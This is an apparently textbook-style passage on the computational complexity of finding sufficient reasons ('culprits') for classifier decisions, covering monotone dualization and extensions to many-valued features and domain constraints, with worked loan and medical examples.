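TDDs are small for CNFs whose variables interact in a nearly tree-like pattern, which Capelli and colleagues measure by *treewidth*. OBDDs can be much larger for such formulas. Like OBDDs, TDDs have a unique smallest form once the arrangement of the features is fixed. SDDs also have a unique form, but it can be exponentially larger than the smallest equivalent SDD.

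TDDs also have decomposable and-gates and, as *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* (2026) notes, can be negated in polynomial time. These two properties are enough to compute complete reasons. A TDD for Δ gives the complete reasons for refusals directly, and negating it once gives those for approvals. However, TDDs are less compact than SDDs, exponentially so for some functions.

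## Complexity proofs: finding one culprit, a shortest one, or all of them

Evaluating the complete reason answers many questions about culprits, but a bank that must explain a decision to a customer needs an actual culprit. It may want any culprit, a shortest one, or all of them. How hard these are to find depends on the form of the classifier. In the table, "easy" means polynomial time, except that for listing all culprits it means *output-polynomial* time, which is polynomial in the combined length of the input and the list.

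| form of the classifier | one culprit | a shortest culprit | all culprits |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighted score with a threshold | easy | easy | easy |
| decision tree | easy | NP-hard | no easy method known |
| OBDD, SDD, Decision-DNNF | easy | NP-hard | no easy method known |
| CNF, for approvals | easy | NP-hard | no easy method known |
| CNF, for refusals | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| random forest, neural network | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

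### One culprit

An algorithm can find a culprit by starting with the whole instance and going through its characteristics in any order. It drops each one and tests whether the remaining characteristics still guarantee the decision. If they don't, it puts the dropped characteristic back. What is left after one pass is a culprit. For the loan customer {¬d, ¬g, h, i}, two different orders produce two different culprits.

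| step | order ¬d, ¬g, h, i | order ¬d, ¬g, i, h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {¬g, h, i} is not enough, so ¬d goes back | {¬g, h, i} is not enough, so ¬d goes back |
| 2 | {¬d, h, i} is enough | {¬d, h, i} is enough |
| 3 | {¬d, i} is enough | {¬d, h} is enough |
| 4 | {¬d} is not enough, so i goes back | {¬d} is not enough, so h goes back |
| culprit | {¬d, i} | {¬d, h} |

One round is enough because the set only shrinks. If {¬g, h, i} cannot guarantee the loan without ¬d, no subset of it can, so we never need to try removing ¬d again. The order of removal affects which culprit we find, and we can reach any culprit by trying to remove its members last. If we try to remove the protected characteristics first, we find a culprit that contains none of them whenever one exists, so a single run also shows whether the decision is biased.

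With m features the algorithm makes m tests, so its running time depends on how long each test takes. A test conditions Δ on the remaining characteristics and checks whether the result is valid (for an approval) or unsatisfiable (for a refusal). Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) showed in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* that finding one culprit takes polynomial time on every type of circuit that allows conditioning and both checks in polynomial time. These types include deterministic DNNFs (d-DNNFs) and their special cases, such as OBDDs, SDDs and Decision-DNNFs.

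On a d-DNNF, checking satisfiability takes one pass, and so does counting the accepted instances. The count settles validity, because a formula with k free features is valid exactly when it accepts all 2ᵏ combinations. Take the loan circuit from the previous section,

Δ = (d ∧ g ∧ i) ∨ (¬d ∧ (h ∨ (¬h ∧ i))).

Conditioning on {h, i} leaves (d ∧ g) ∨ ¬d, which accepts three of the four combinations of D and G, one through d ∧ g and two through ¬d. So {h, i} does not guarantee a loan. For the refused applicant {d, ¬g, h, i}, conditioning on {d, ¬g} makes both parts of the circuit false, so these two characteristics guarantee the refusal. Conditioning on d alone leaves g ∧ i, which is satisfiable, so the default alone does not guarantee it.

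Both checks use the circuit for Δ, so finding a culprit for an approval does not require the extra conditions needed to compute its complete reason. The deletion algorithm therefore takes polynomial time even on Vinall-Smeeth's structured d-DNNFs, whose negations have no small structured DNNFs.

For unrestricted formulas, the test itself is hard. When the classifier is a CNF, approvals are easy to check, since one pass over the clauses shows whether a term implies the formula, but refusals are hard. To decide whether a CNF φ is satisfiable, we can treat it as a classifier and pick any instance. If the instance satisfies φ, then φ is satisfiable. If not, the classifier refuses the instance, and the empty set is the only culprit exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. A polynomial-time method for finding one culprit would therefore solve SAT.

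Random forests have the same difficulty. If φ has m clauses of three literals each, a forest of 2m − 1 trees can compute it. Each clause gets a small tree that tests its three features and votes to accept if the clause is true. The other m − 1 trees always vote to refuse, so a majority accepts exactly when all m clause trees do. A neural network with one hidden layer can also compute φ. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if its clause has no true literal and 0 otherwise, and the output unit accepts if all hidden units output 0. Explaining the refusals of such models is therefore as hard as satisfiability, though programs can still run the deletion algorithm by giving each test to a SAT solver.

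Huang and colleagues use the same procedure to find one necessary reason. It starts with S equal to the whole instance and tries the characteristics one at a time, removing each from S if the characteristics then outside S would not guarantee the decision. For the loan customer, trying them in the order ¬d, ¬g, h, i gives {h, i}, and the order h, i, ¬g, ¬d gives {¬d}.

### A shortest culprit

The answers on an instance's path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf guarantee the decision, so they explain it, though some may be redundant. Unfolding the four-node loan diagram gives a tree with five tests, because the income test appears twice, once after the guarantor test and once after the home test.

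The applicant {d, g, h, i} follows the path D, G, I and gets the loan. The path gives the explanation {d, g, i}, but the only culprit is {g, i}, so a reader of the path could wrongly conclude that the default helped. This happens even though the tree has only five tests, the fewest possible for a tree that computes the loan rule.

We can remove the redundant answers by running the deletion algorithm on the path. This gives a culprit, but not always a shortest one. To see what finding a shortest one involves, look at the leaves with the opposite decision. For each such leaf, collect the instance's characteristics that conflict with the path to it. The loan customer {¬d, ¬g, h, i} conflicts with the three refusing leaves as follows:

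| path to the refusing leaf | conflicting characteristics of the customer |
|---|---|
| d, ¬g | {¬d} |
| d, g, ¬i | {¬d, ¬g, i} |
| ¬d, ¬h, ¬i | {h, i} |

A set of her characteristics guarantees the loan exactly when it blocks every refusing leaf, that is, when it shares an element with every conflict set in the right-hand column. The culprits are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. The necessary reasons are the conflict sets that contain no other conflict set, here {¬d} and {h, i}. A tree has at most one necessary reason per opposing leaf, and we can compute them all in polynomial time. A shortest culprit is a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard to find.

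Every hitting-set problem arises in this way. Given m sets of features, E₁, …, Eₘ, we can define a classifier that refuses exactly m instances, where the j-th has "no" for the features in Eⱼ and "yes" for all the others. A tree can test the features in a fixed order and accept as soon as the answers match none of the refused instances. With n features, this tree has at most m · n test nodes. It accepts the instance with "yes" everywhere, which conflicts with the refusing leaves on exactly E₁, …, Eₘ, so the culprits of that instance are the minimal hitting sets of these m sets.

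Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision tree's decision has a culprit with at most k characteristics. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and lies in NP. The tree above tests the features in the same order on every path, so merging its repeated parts turns it into an OBDD. Finding a shortest culprit is therefore NP-hard for OBDDs too, and for every circuit type that OBDDs translate into easily, including SDDs and Decision-DNNFs.

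The deletion algorithm can return a culprit much longer than the shortest one. If the sets are {b, a₁}, {b, a₂}, …, {b, a₁₀₀}, the instance has two culprits, {b} and {a₁, …, a₁₀₀}. If the algorithm drops b first, it returns the one with 100 characteristics.

Weighted scores are an exception. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a clean record, 3 for a home, 2 for a high income and 1 for a guarantor, and requires 6. An applicant with all four has 10 points, so she can lose 4 and still qualify. To find a shortest culprit, we drop the characteristics worth the fewest points first. Dropping the guarantor and the income loses 3 points. Dropping the home as well would lose 6, so the clean record and the home remain as a shortest culprit. Barceló and colleagues showed that a shortest culprit can be found in polynomial time for all classifiers of this kind, including naive Bayes classifiers, even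 though counting the positive instances of a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard.

Barceló and colleagues placed the problem of finding a short sufficient set for a neural network's decision one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. An algorithm has to guess the set and then check that no way of completing it changes the decision. Even if any NP problem could be solved in one step, this could not be done in polynomial time unless the hierarchy collapses.

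Shortest necessary reasons are much easier to find. The pass through the complete reason described in the previous section computes their length by taking the minimum at and-gates and the sum at or-gates. Darwiche and Ji extend this pass to list them all in output-polynomial time if the inputs of each or-gate share no variables. An and-gate collects the lists of the inputs that attain the minimum. An or-gate combines every entry from one input with every entry from the other. Because the inputs share no variables, all the combinations are different and equally long, so no list that contributes to the result is longer than the result itself.

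The same approach fails for culprits because the gates swap roles. A culprit must satisfy both inputs of an and-gate, and the two inputs may share characteristics. For example, the complete reason for {¬d, g, h, i} is (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ (g ∧ i)). The culprit {g, i} satisfies the first input with i and the second with g and i. Adding the lengths gives 3 instead of 2 because i is counted twice.

Shortest explanations behave differently when they cover a whole class. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study conditions that every instance in a class satisfies. For example, if Bob's college admits only applicants with good grades, then good grades are a *global* necessary reason for admission. A condition can also say that two features have equal or different values. The most informative condition is the one that the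 fewest instances satisfy.

For global necessary reasons, Calautti and colleagues found that minimality by number of instances and minimality by set inclusion give the same conditions. Joining two global necessary reasons with "and" gives another one, so there is a single strongest condition, up to equivalence. They can therefore find a minimal global necessary reason in polynomial time for weighted scores, decision trees and binary decision diagrams. For neural networks, even checking that a condition is a global necessary reason is as hard as checking that a formula is unsatisfiable. Culprits, unlike global necessary reasons, can't always be combined into a stronger one. The sets {¬d, h} and {¬d, i} both guarantee the customer's loan, but the characteristic they share does not.

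### All culprits

Darwiche and Hirth list the culprits with a recursion on the circuit for the complete reason, working from the literals up.

- A literal ℓ has the list {ℓ}.
- An or-gate merges the lists of its inputs.
- An and-gate combines every set from one input with every set from the other.
- After each step, the algorithm deletes any set that contains another set on the list.

Merging is enough at an or-gate because the circuit is monotone. Suppose a set γ guarantees α ∨ β. When the members of γ are true and everything else is false, at least one of the gate's inputs, α or β, is true. That input stays true however the other characteristics change, so γ guarantees it by itself.

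For (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ (g ∧ i)), the left input has the list {h}, {i} and the right input has {¬d}, {g, i}. Taking the union of one set from each list gives {¬d, h}, {g, h, i}, {¬d, i} and {g, i}. Since {g, h, i} contains {g, i}, it isn't minimal and is dropped, leaving three culprits.

Darwiche and Ji's search for shortest culprits limits the length of the sets it considers. In the example, a limit of 2 excludes {g, h, i} and a limit of 1 leaves no culprits, so the three culprits of length 2 are the shortest. The limit saves work whenever short culprits exist, but the worst case is still exponential.

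The recursion must start from the complete reason, not from an arbitrary formula for the classifier. Darwiche and Hirth show why with the formula (x ∧ z) ∨ (y ∧ ¬z). Its two terms are prime implicants and together are equivalent to the formula, so a method that looks for a *cover* (a set of prime implicants equivalent to the formula) may return only these two. For the instance {x, y, z}, this cover contains only one culprit, {x, z}. The consensus term {x, y} is also a culprit, since the decision is positive for either value of Z when x and y both hold. If Z is a protected feature, the decision looks biased when {x, z} is the only known culprit, but {x, y} proves that it is not.

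We could list all the prime implicants of Δ_δ and keep those contained in δ. Listing them takes output-polynomial time on a Decision-DNNF. A decision gate φ = (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β) has three kinds of prime implicants: those of α ∧ β, those of α that do not imply β (with x added), and those of β that do not imply α (with ¬x added). To find those of α ∧ β, we combine every prime implicant of α with every prime implicant of β, then delete the inconsistent and non-minimal results.

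This stays manageable because α never has more prime implicants than φ. For each prime implicant τ of α, either τ or τ ∪ {x} is a prime implicant of φ, and different τ give different results. At a decomposable and-gate, every combination of the inputs' prime implicants is prime, so again no input has more prime implicants than the gate. If the whole formula has N prime implicants, each step therefore handles at most about N² combinations.

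But N can be vastly larger than the number of culprits. Suppose the office that wants one document from each of 30 pairs has a stricter rule for postal applications, which must include the first document of every pair. With p for "applied by post", xₖ for the first document of pair k and yₖ for the second, the classifier is

(p ∧ x₁ ∧ … ∧ x₃₀) ∨ (¬p ∧ (x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ … ∧ (x₃₀ ∨ y₃₀)).

It has 2³⁰ prime implicants. An applicant who posts all 60 documents has a single culprit, {x₁, …, x₃₀}, so the search would go through more than a billion prime implicants to find it. The recursion on the complete reason also builds a list of 2³⁰ sets, for the branch this applicant did not take. The argument that kept the lists short no longer applies, because a branch can have far more sufficient sets made of the instance's characteristics than the whole classifier has.

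### Monotone dualization

An output-polynomial method for listing culprits in general would settle the old problem of whether *monotone dualization* can be done in output-polynomial time. Monotone dualization is the task of listing all minimal hitting sets of a given family of sets, or equivalently all prime implicants of a CNF without negations. The construction that rejects one instance for each set turns any such family into a decision tree whose all-"yes" instance has exactly these hitting sets as its culprits. Conversely, the culprits of any decision made by a tree are the minimal hitting sets of that decision's conflict sets. So listing culprits is equivalent to monotone dualization for decision trees, and at least as hard for Decision-DNNFs.

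The best general algorithm dates from 1996 and is due to Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan. It tests whether a list L of minimal hitting sets of a family H is complete. If L is complete, then every choice of elements either contains a set from L or misses some set in H completely, and never both. Let N be the combined size of H and L. The test rests on three observations:

1. At least one set in H or L has at most log₂ N elements. If all were longer, a random choice of elements would have a positive chance of neither containing a set from L nor missing one from H.
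2. Every set in the other family shares an element with this short set. Some element of the short set therefore occurs in at least a fraction 1/log₂ N of the other family.
3. Splitting into two cases, with that element and without it, removes all those sets in one of the cases. The recursion continues on both.

Suppose we know the loan customer's necessary reasons, {¬d} and {h, i}, but have found only one culprit, {¬d, h}. In the case with h, the family of necessary reasons and the list of culprits both shrink to {¬d}, so they match. In the case without h, the family becomes {¬d}, {i} and the list is empty. The mismatch is due to the missing culprit, {¬d, i}.

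The faster of Fredman and Khachiyan's two algorithms takes time N^O(log N / log log N), which is quasipolynomial. Ignoring constants, the exponent is 4 for N = 65,536 and about 11 for N = 2⁶⁴. No one has improved this bound for the general problem since 1996, but the evidence that no polynomial algorithm exists became much stronger in October 2026.

*An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026) reduces 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for CNFs with at most three literals per clause, to the completeness test. GPT-6 Astra found the original proof. The proof splits the n variables of a 3SAT formula into k blocks and creates one element for each way of setting a block's variables, so choosing one element from each block gives an assignment. The family H has a set for each block and a set for each clause, and a choice of one element per block hits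 every set exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

But other minimal hitting sets take several elements from the same block, and there may be too many to list. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore replace each set in H with many larger ones, chosen so that any two elements of the same block together hit almost all of them. Every minimal hitting set that uses a block twice then has at most 2t elements, where t is chosen so that 2t is less than k. All the short hitting sets can go on the list L, which is complete exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For culprits, this means that even when all of a decision's short culprits are known, it can be hard to tell whether a longer one exists.

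The constructed families have size 2^O(n^(2/3) · (log n)^(1/3)), so a polynomial-time completeness test would solve 3SAT in time of about the same form. This would contradict the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the conjecture that 3SAT with n variables requires time 2^(εn) for some constant ε > 0. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that dualization has no output-polynomial algorithm if ETH holds.

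Two weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a proof found by an internal Claude model and formalized in Lean. The conclusion about dualization still holds under a weaker assumption. The new algorithms take time 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)), only slightly less than exponential. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0.

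A polynomial-time completeness test would solve 3SAT in time exponential in roughly n^(2/3), which would contradict SH. If SH holds, no dualization algorithm runs in time N^((log N)^c) for any c below 1/2. The best known algorithm takes time N raised to almost log N, so under SH the true complexity lies between these two bounds.

The refutation of ETH also makes no practical difference to the search for culprits. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer can store an input that large.

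A proof that assumes only P ≠ NP would need a different approach. If unsatisfiability could be reduced to the completeness test in polynomial time, Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithm would solve every problem in NP in quasipolynomial time. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that P ≠ NP alone does not rule that out. *Roman Hitting Functions* (2026) still treats as open whether minimal hitting sets can be listed with *polynomial delay*, meaning at most polynomial time between one set and the next.

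The two existing algorithms, though, have lower bounds that need no assumption. *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (Elbassioni, 2026) proves that on some inputs the simpler algorithm makes at least N^Ω(log N) recursive calls and the faster one at least N^Ω(√(log N / log log N)), where Ω means "at least in proportion to". Implementations run much faster than the known upper bounds, which had suggested that better analysis might lower those bounds to a polynomial. The new lower bounds rule this out for both algorithms but do not apply to others.

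Elbassioni also studies *Berge multiplication*, which processes the sets of H one at a time and updates the list of minimal hitting sets after each. Darwiche and Hirth's recursion does the same on a monotone CNF if it processes the clauses one at a time. For some families, every order produces an intermediate list of size N^Ω(√(log N / log log N)), so choosing the order well does not always keep the lists short.

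### Listing culprits together with necessary reasons

The completeness test needs all the necessary reasons, which are easy to get from a decision tree but not from most circuits. Huang and colleagues avoid this by listing culprits and necessary reasons together. At each step, a solver looks for a set of characteristics that contains no known culprit and hits every known necessary reason. If this set guarantees the decision, deletion shrinks it to a new culprit. If it doesn't, the characteristics outside it contain a new necessary reason, which deletion also finds. When no such set exists, both lists are complete. For the loan customer, the search could go as follows:

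| set proposed | enough for the loan? | new finding |
|---|---|---|
| {} | no | necessary reason {h, i} |
| {h} | no | necessary reason {¬d} |
| {¬d, h} | yes | culprit {¬d, h} |
| {¬d, i} | yes | culprit {¬d, i} |
| none left | | |

This takes one call to the solver for each culprit or necessary reason, plus one final call. Huang and colleagues use a solver for NP problems, but each call is a completeness question, which Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithm can answer. For a d-DNNF, we can therefore list both kinds of explanation in time quasipolynomial in the combined length of the two lists.

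However, there can be many more necessary reasons than culprits. If the office accepted anyone with both documents from at least one of 30 pairs, an applicant with all 60 documents would have 30 culprits and 2³⁰ necessary reasons. The joint method can still produce culprits early, but confirming that it has found them all requires going through the necessary reasons.

Some restrictions make the problem easier. Kobayashi and colleagues cite output-polynomial algorithms for families in which every set has at most a fixed number of elements. For example, if a decision tree's necessary reasons all have at most three characteristics, an algorithm can list all the culprits in output-polynomial time. They also cite polynomial-delay algorithms for families in which each element belongs to at most a fixed number of sets. For weighted scores, João Marques-Silva and colleagues showed in 2020 how to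 list all the culprits with polynomial delay, even though a single decision can have exponentially many.

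## Counterexamples to the Boolean definition and the revisions they prompted

The classifiers so far have had only two-valued features, and every combination of values has counted as an instance. Real data is rarely like this. Blood type has four values, income is a number, and some combinations, such as male and pregnant, don't occur. The plain definition of a culprit still applies to such data, but it can give culprits that are uninformative or needlessly long. Even without these complications, some culprits are too long to read. Researchers have revised the definition to deal with each of these problems.

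### Features with many values

In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche consider a classifier that uses age, weight and blood type to predict whether a patient is susceptible to a disease. For patients aged 55 or over, its decisions are as follows.

| | type A | type B | type AB | type O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| underweight | yes | yes | yes | no |
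| normal weight | yes | yes | no | no |
| overweight | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Susan is over 55, overweight and has type A blood, so the classifier judges her susceptible. It would not if she were younger. A culprit is still a minimal subset of her characteristics that guarantees the decision. She has two culprits, {55+, overweight} and {55+, type A}.

The quantifier needs a new definition. For a feature X with values x₁, …, xₙ, Darwiche and Marquis suggested

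∀xᵢ·φ = (φ|xᵢ) ∧ ⋀ (xᵢ ∨ (φ|xⱼ)),

where ⋀ joins one such part with "and" for every j other than i. With two values this is the Boolean definition. If xᵢ is type A, quantifying it keeps every patient with type A who satisfies φ. It keeps a patient with another type only if φ would hold for all four types.

Darwiche and Ji proved that this operator still gives a complete reason whose prime implicants are the culprits, and that their formula for decision diagrams is a special case of a construction for any *decision graph*. A decision graph is a decision tree whose branches may merge, and each of its edges carries a set of values. The construction works up from the leaves:

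- A leaf gives true if its class is the one the instance received, and false otherwise.
- A node joins its edges with "and". The edge that the instance follows contributes the result from below. Every other edge contributes the result from below ∨ the instance's own value.

Suppose a tree tests age, then weight, then blood type. The blood type nodes for underweight and normal-weight patients both give "type A". The weight node turns each of these into "type A ∨ overweight", and her own edge gives true. The edge for younger patients gives false, so the age node adds "55+". The complete reason is

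55+ ∧ (type A ∨ overweight).

The construction takes linear time. It yields a monotone circuit in which the inputs to each or-gate share no variables, so the one-pass methods described earlier, such as the one for the shortest necessary reasons, still work.

It also covers classifiers with more than two classes. Darwiche gives the example of a bank that can approve a large loan, approve a small one or decline. An applicant approved for a small loan may want to know why she didn't get a large one. To answer her, we merge "small" and "declined" into one class by marking both kinds of leaf true. The necessary reasons for this merged decision are the minimal sets of characteristics she could change to get the large loan.

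Numeric features need one more step. A decision tree only compares a number with thresholds, so it cannot tell apart two numbers that lie between the same neighbouring thresholds. A feature with n thresholds therefore becomes a feature with n + 1 values, each of them an interval. One of Darwiche's trees tests age against 18 and 40, and body mass index (BMI) against 25, 27 and 30. It answers "yes" in these cases:

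- under 18 with a BMI of at least 30
- from 18 to 39 with a BMI of at least 27
- 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25

Some paths test age twice, first against 18 and then against 40. Darwiche and Ji's construction allows this if each later test splits only the values that can still reach it.

A person aged 42 with a BMI of 28 gets a "yes". The only culprit is the whole instance, {40 or over, BMI from 27 to 30}. It suggests that the upper limit of 30 matters, but a BMI of 35 would also have given a "yes". More thresholds make this worse. Darwiche mentions random forests whose thresholds give a feature thousands of values, and a culprit for such a forest would confine each numeric feature it includes to a tiny range.

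### Sets of values

Susan's culprits have the same weakness. Type B would have led to the same decision as type A, but {55+, type A} does not show this. Ji and Darwiche compare her classifier with a second one that, among patients aged 55 or over, clears only those who are underweight and have type B or AB. The two classifiers disagree on five of the twelve combinations in the table, yet Susan has the same culprits under both.

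Ji and Darwiche therefore let explanations use sets of values, as long as each set includes the value of the instance being explained. Their *general reason* is the weakest formula that is built from such sets with "and" and "or", holds for that instance and implies the class formula. To compute it, we take each characteristic x of that instance in turn and replace φ with φ ∧ (φ|x). An instance satisfies the result if it stays in its class no matter which of its values we change to Susan's. To satisfy the complete reason, which is stricter, an instance must stay in its class however we change the features on which it differs from Susan.

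For decision graphs, the construction above needs only one change. An edge that the instance does not follow now contributes the set of *all* values that avoid the edge, where before it contributed only the instance's own value. For Susan this gives 55+ together with

(type A or B ∨ underweight or overweight) ∧ (type A, B or AB ∨ normal or overweight).

A *general culprit* (Ji and Darwiche call it a general sufficient reason) is a prime implicant of the general reason such that no other prime implicant uses only some of its features. Susan's are {55+, overweight} and {55+, type A or B}. Under the second classifier they are {55+, type A or O} and {55+, normal or overweight}, so the difference between the classifiers is now visible. The 42-year-old has the general culprits {18 or over, BMI at least 27} and {40 or over, BMI at least 25}.

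Without the condition on features, some explanations would not yield culprits. Susan's general reason has a third prime implicant, {55+, underweight or overweight, type A, B or AB}, which mentions all three features. The characteristics of hers that match it make up her whole instance, which is not a culprit. Arthur Choi and colleagues had proposed explanations of this kind in 2020 without the condition. Ji and Darwiche prove that, with the condition, replacing each set of values with the instance's own value always produces a culprit, and that every culprit can be produced this way.

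The general definition improves necessary reasons even more. One of Susan's necessary reasons is {overweight, type A}, which means that some change to both characteristics would overturn the decision, but only three of the six possible changes do. The general version has two conditions, "overweight, or type A, B or AB" and "underweight or overweight, or type A or B". Any change to her weight and blood type that breaks either condition overturns the decision, and each of the three changes that overturn it breaks at least one condition.

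The condition on features makes general culprits discard information. For example, the classifier judges underweight patients over 55 with type AB susceptible, but neither of Susan's general culprits covers them. Joining ordinary culprits with "or" gives back the complete reason, but joining general culprits does not always give back the general reason. The general reason can also fail to abstract anything. Susan's holds for every patient over 55 whom the classifier judges susceptible, so it is just the classifier's rule for her age group. The complete reason had the same problem for the loan applicant who had everything in her favour. General culprits are also no easier to compute, since they are the same as ordinary culprits when every feature has two values.

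*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) widens a single culprit by solving two optimization problems for each number in it, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. Each range stays fixed once found, so the result depends on the order of the features. For the 42-year-old with a BMI of 28, widening age first gives "18 or over" and then "BMI at least 27". Widening BMI first gives "BMI at least 25" and then "40 or over". Each order gives one of the two general culprits.

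*ReasonX* (2026), a paper on reasoning about the decisions of decision trees, raises a different objection. Culprits are undefined for an incomplete instance, such as a form with an age but no BMI, because different BMIs may lead to different decisions. Darwiche and Marquis's explanations for populations cover such a form when every completion of it gets the same decision. When the decisions differ, the classifier has not yet made a decision for a culprit to explain.

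### Impossible instances

Many programs replace a many-valued feature with one yes-or-no feature for each value. Blood type then becomes four features with 16 combinations, only four of which can occur, since everyone has exactly one blood type. The Boolean definition still requires a culprit to guarantee the decision for impossible patients with two blood types or none.

Gorji and Rubin (2022) give a medical example in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, then "drug A and not drug B" is a needlessly long explanation, because "drug A" already rules out drug B. Gorji and Rubin write the background knowledge as a formula κ that is true of exactly the possible instances. A set of characteristics is then sufficient if every *possible* instance that contains it gets the same decision. Martin Cooper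 and João Marques-Silva arrived at the same definition at about the same time.

Suppose the bank accepts applications from people with an earlier default only if they have a guarantor, so the constraint κ is ¬d ∨ g. Without this constraint, the loan customer {¬d, ¬g, h, i} had the culprits {¬d, h} and {¬d, i}. Under the constraint, {i} is enough, because every applicant with a high income either has never defaulted or has a guarantor, and the bank lends in both cases.

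Gorji and Rubin reduce the new problem to the old one. A set γ guarantees the decision on every possible instance exactly when γ implies κ ⇒ Δ_δ, because this formula is true wherever κ is false. We can therefore explain κ ⇒ Δ_δ with any existing method. For the bank's approvals it has the CNF

(d ∨ h ∨ i) ∧ (¬g ∨ h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ ¬g ∨ i).

Deleting the literals that do not describe the customer and then removing a redundant clause leaves (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ ¬g ∨ i). Its prime implicants are {i}, {¬d, h} and {¬g, h}.

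If we explain κ ∧ Δ_δ instead of κ ⇒ Δ_δ, a culprit must also guarantee that the instance is possible. Gorji and Rubin show the effect on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from a head injury. For one patient, explaining κ ∧ Δ_δ gives a single culprit that lists the patient's age group and four medical categories and also rules out all the other categories. Explaining κ ⇒ Δ_δ gives a culprit with three characteristics: age group 1, motor category 5 and pupil category 1.

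Taking constraints into account never makes the shortest culprit longer. An ordinary culprit remains sufficient when a constraint rules out some instances, so it always contains a culprit under the constraint. In the head injury study, Gorji and Rubin looked at the 5,440 possible patients without a culprit of one or two characteristics. Taking constraints into account raised the share with a culprit of three characteristics from 27% to 56%.

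Building κ ⇒ Δ_δ takes linear time for formulas and polynomial time for OBDDs, but complicated constraints can make explanation hard even for a trivial classifier. Suppose the constraint is any CNF ψ with a new literal x added to each clause, which makes it equivalent to x ∨ ψ, and the classifier accepts exactly the instances with x. For an accepted instance, the empty set is a culprit exactly when no possible instance has ¬x, that is, when ψ is unsatisfiable. Finding one culprit under arbitrary constraints is therefore NP-hard even for a decision tree with a single test, although without constraints it is easy for every decision tree.

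The guarantee also holds only if the constraint does. If someone with a default, a high income and no guarantor applies despite the constraint, the bank will refuse her, although {i} was supposed to be enough for approval. This risk grows when the constraints come from data, because a combination missing from the data may be rare rather than impossible. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists deriving constraints from data among the current extensions of the theory.

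### Culprits that follow from other culprits

One of the customer's new culprits, {¬g, h}, is that she owns a home and has *no* guarantor. This is a logically correct reason for the loan, since under the constraint an applicant without a guarantor cannot have defaulted. But the missing guarantor did not help her, and a plain culprit would never include it.

Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, object that Gorji and Rubin's definition can produce redundant culprits. In one example, a classifier accepts anyone who is a woman or pregnant. When it accepts a pregnant woman, the culprits are {woman} and {pregnant}, but the second adds nothing because everyone who is pregnant is a woman.

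The number of such culprits can be exponential. Suppose a student passes a course exactly when she solves at least 10 of 20 exercises, and a classifier gives a certificate to everyone who passed. Under the plain definition, the decision for a student who solved all 20 has a single culprit, {passed}. When the constraint linking exercises to passing is taken into account, every set of 10 exercises she solved is also a culprit, which adds 184,756 more.

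Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to compare culprits by *coverage*, the set of possible instances that contain them. They keep a sufficient set only if no other sufficient set covers all the same instances and more. {¬d, h} covers everyone that {¬g, h} covers, plus homeowners with a guarantor and a clean record, so they discard {¬g, h}. They keep both {i} and {¬d, h} because neither covers every instance the other covers. In the course example, only {passed} remains.

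Different sets can cover the same instances, as {f₁, f₂}, {f₃} and {f₁, f₂, f₃} do when a constraint makes f₃ equivalent to f₁ ∧ f₂. Cooper and Amgoud therefore add two stricter versions. The *minimal* version drops {f₁, f₂, f₃}, and the *preferred* version keeps just one of the other two.

The two approaches differ on the head injury patient. Besides the culprit with "age group 1", this patient has a longer one with "not age group 6" and "not age group 7" instead. Gorji and Rubin report both, since the first is shorter and the second applies to more patients. Selecting by coverage favours the longer one, so a reader who wants short explanations may prefer the older definition.

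Comparing coverage also takes a lot of computation. To confirm that a set qualifies, an algorithm must show that for *every* rival set, *some* instance rules it out, either because the rival fails to guarantee the decision there or because it does not cover more. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They avoid this difficulty by checking only a sample of m instances, such as the training data, which takes polynomial time even if the classifier is a black box. In the table, n is the number of features.

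| definition | must hold for | time to find one | drops culprits that follow from others | culprits for opposite decisions always conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | all combinations | polynomially many SAT calls | no | yes |
| with constraints | possible instances | polynomially many SAT calls | no | yes |
| preferred, by coverage | possible instances | polynomially many calls to a solver for the second level | yes | yes |
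| preferred, by coverage, from a sample | the sample | O(m²n²) | yes | no |

The last column concerns what Cooper and Amgoud call coherence: a culprit for acceptance and a culprit for refusal always disagree on some feature. Plain culprits are coherent because no instance can contain both. Culprits computed from a sample can lack this property. Suppose a classifier sorts animals into mammals and others, and the sample contains mice and eagles but no platypus. "Feeds its young milk" could then explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "lays eggs" why an eagle is not, even though a platypus does both.

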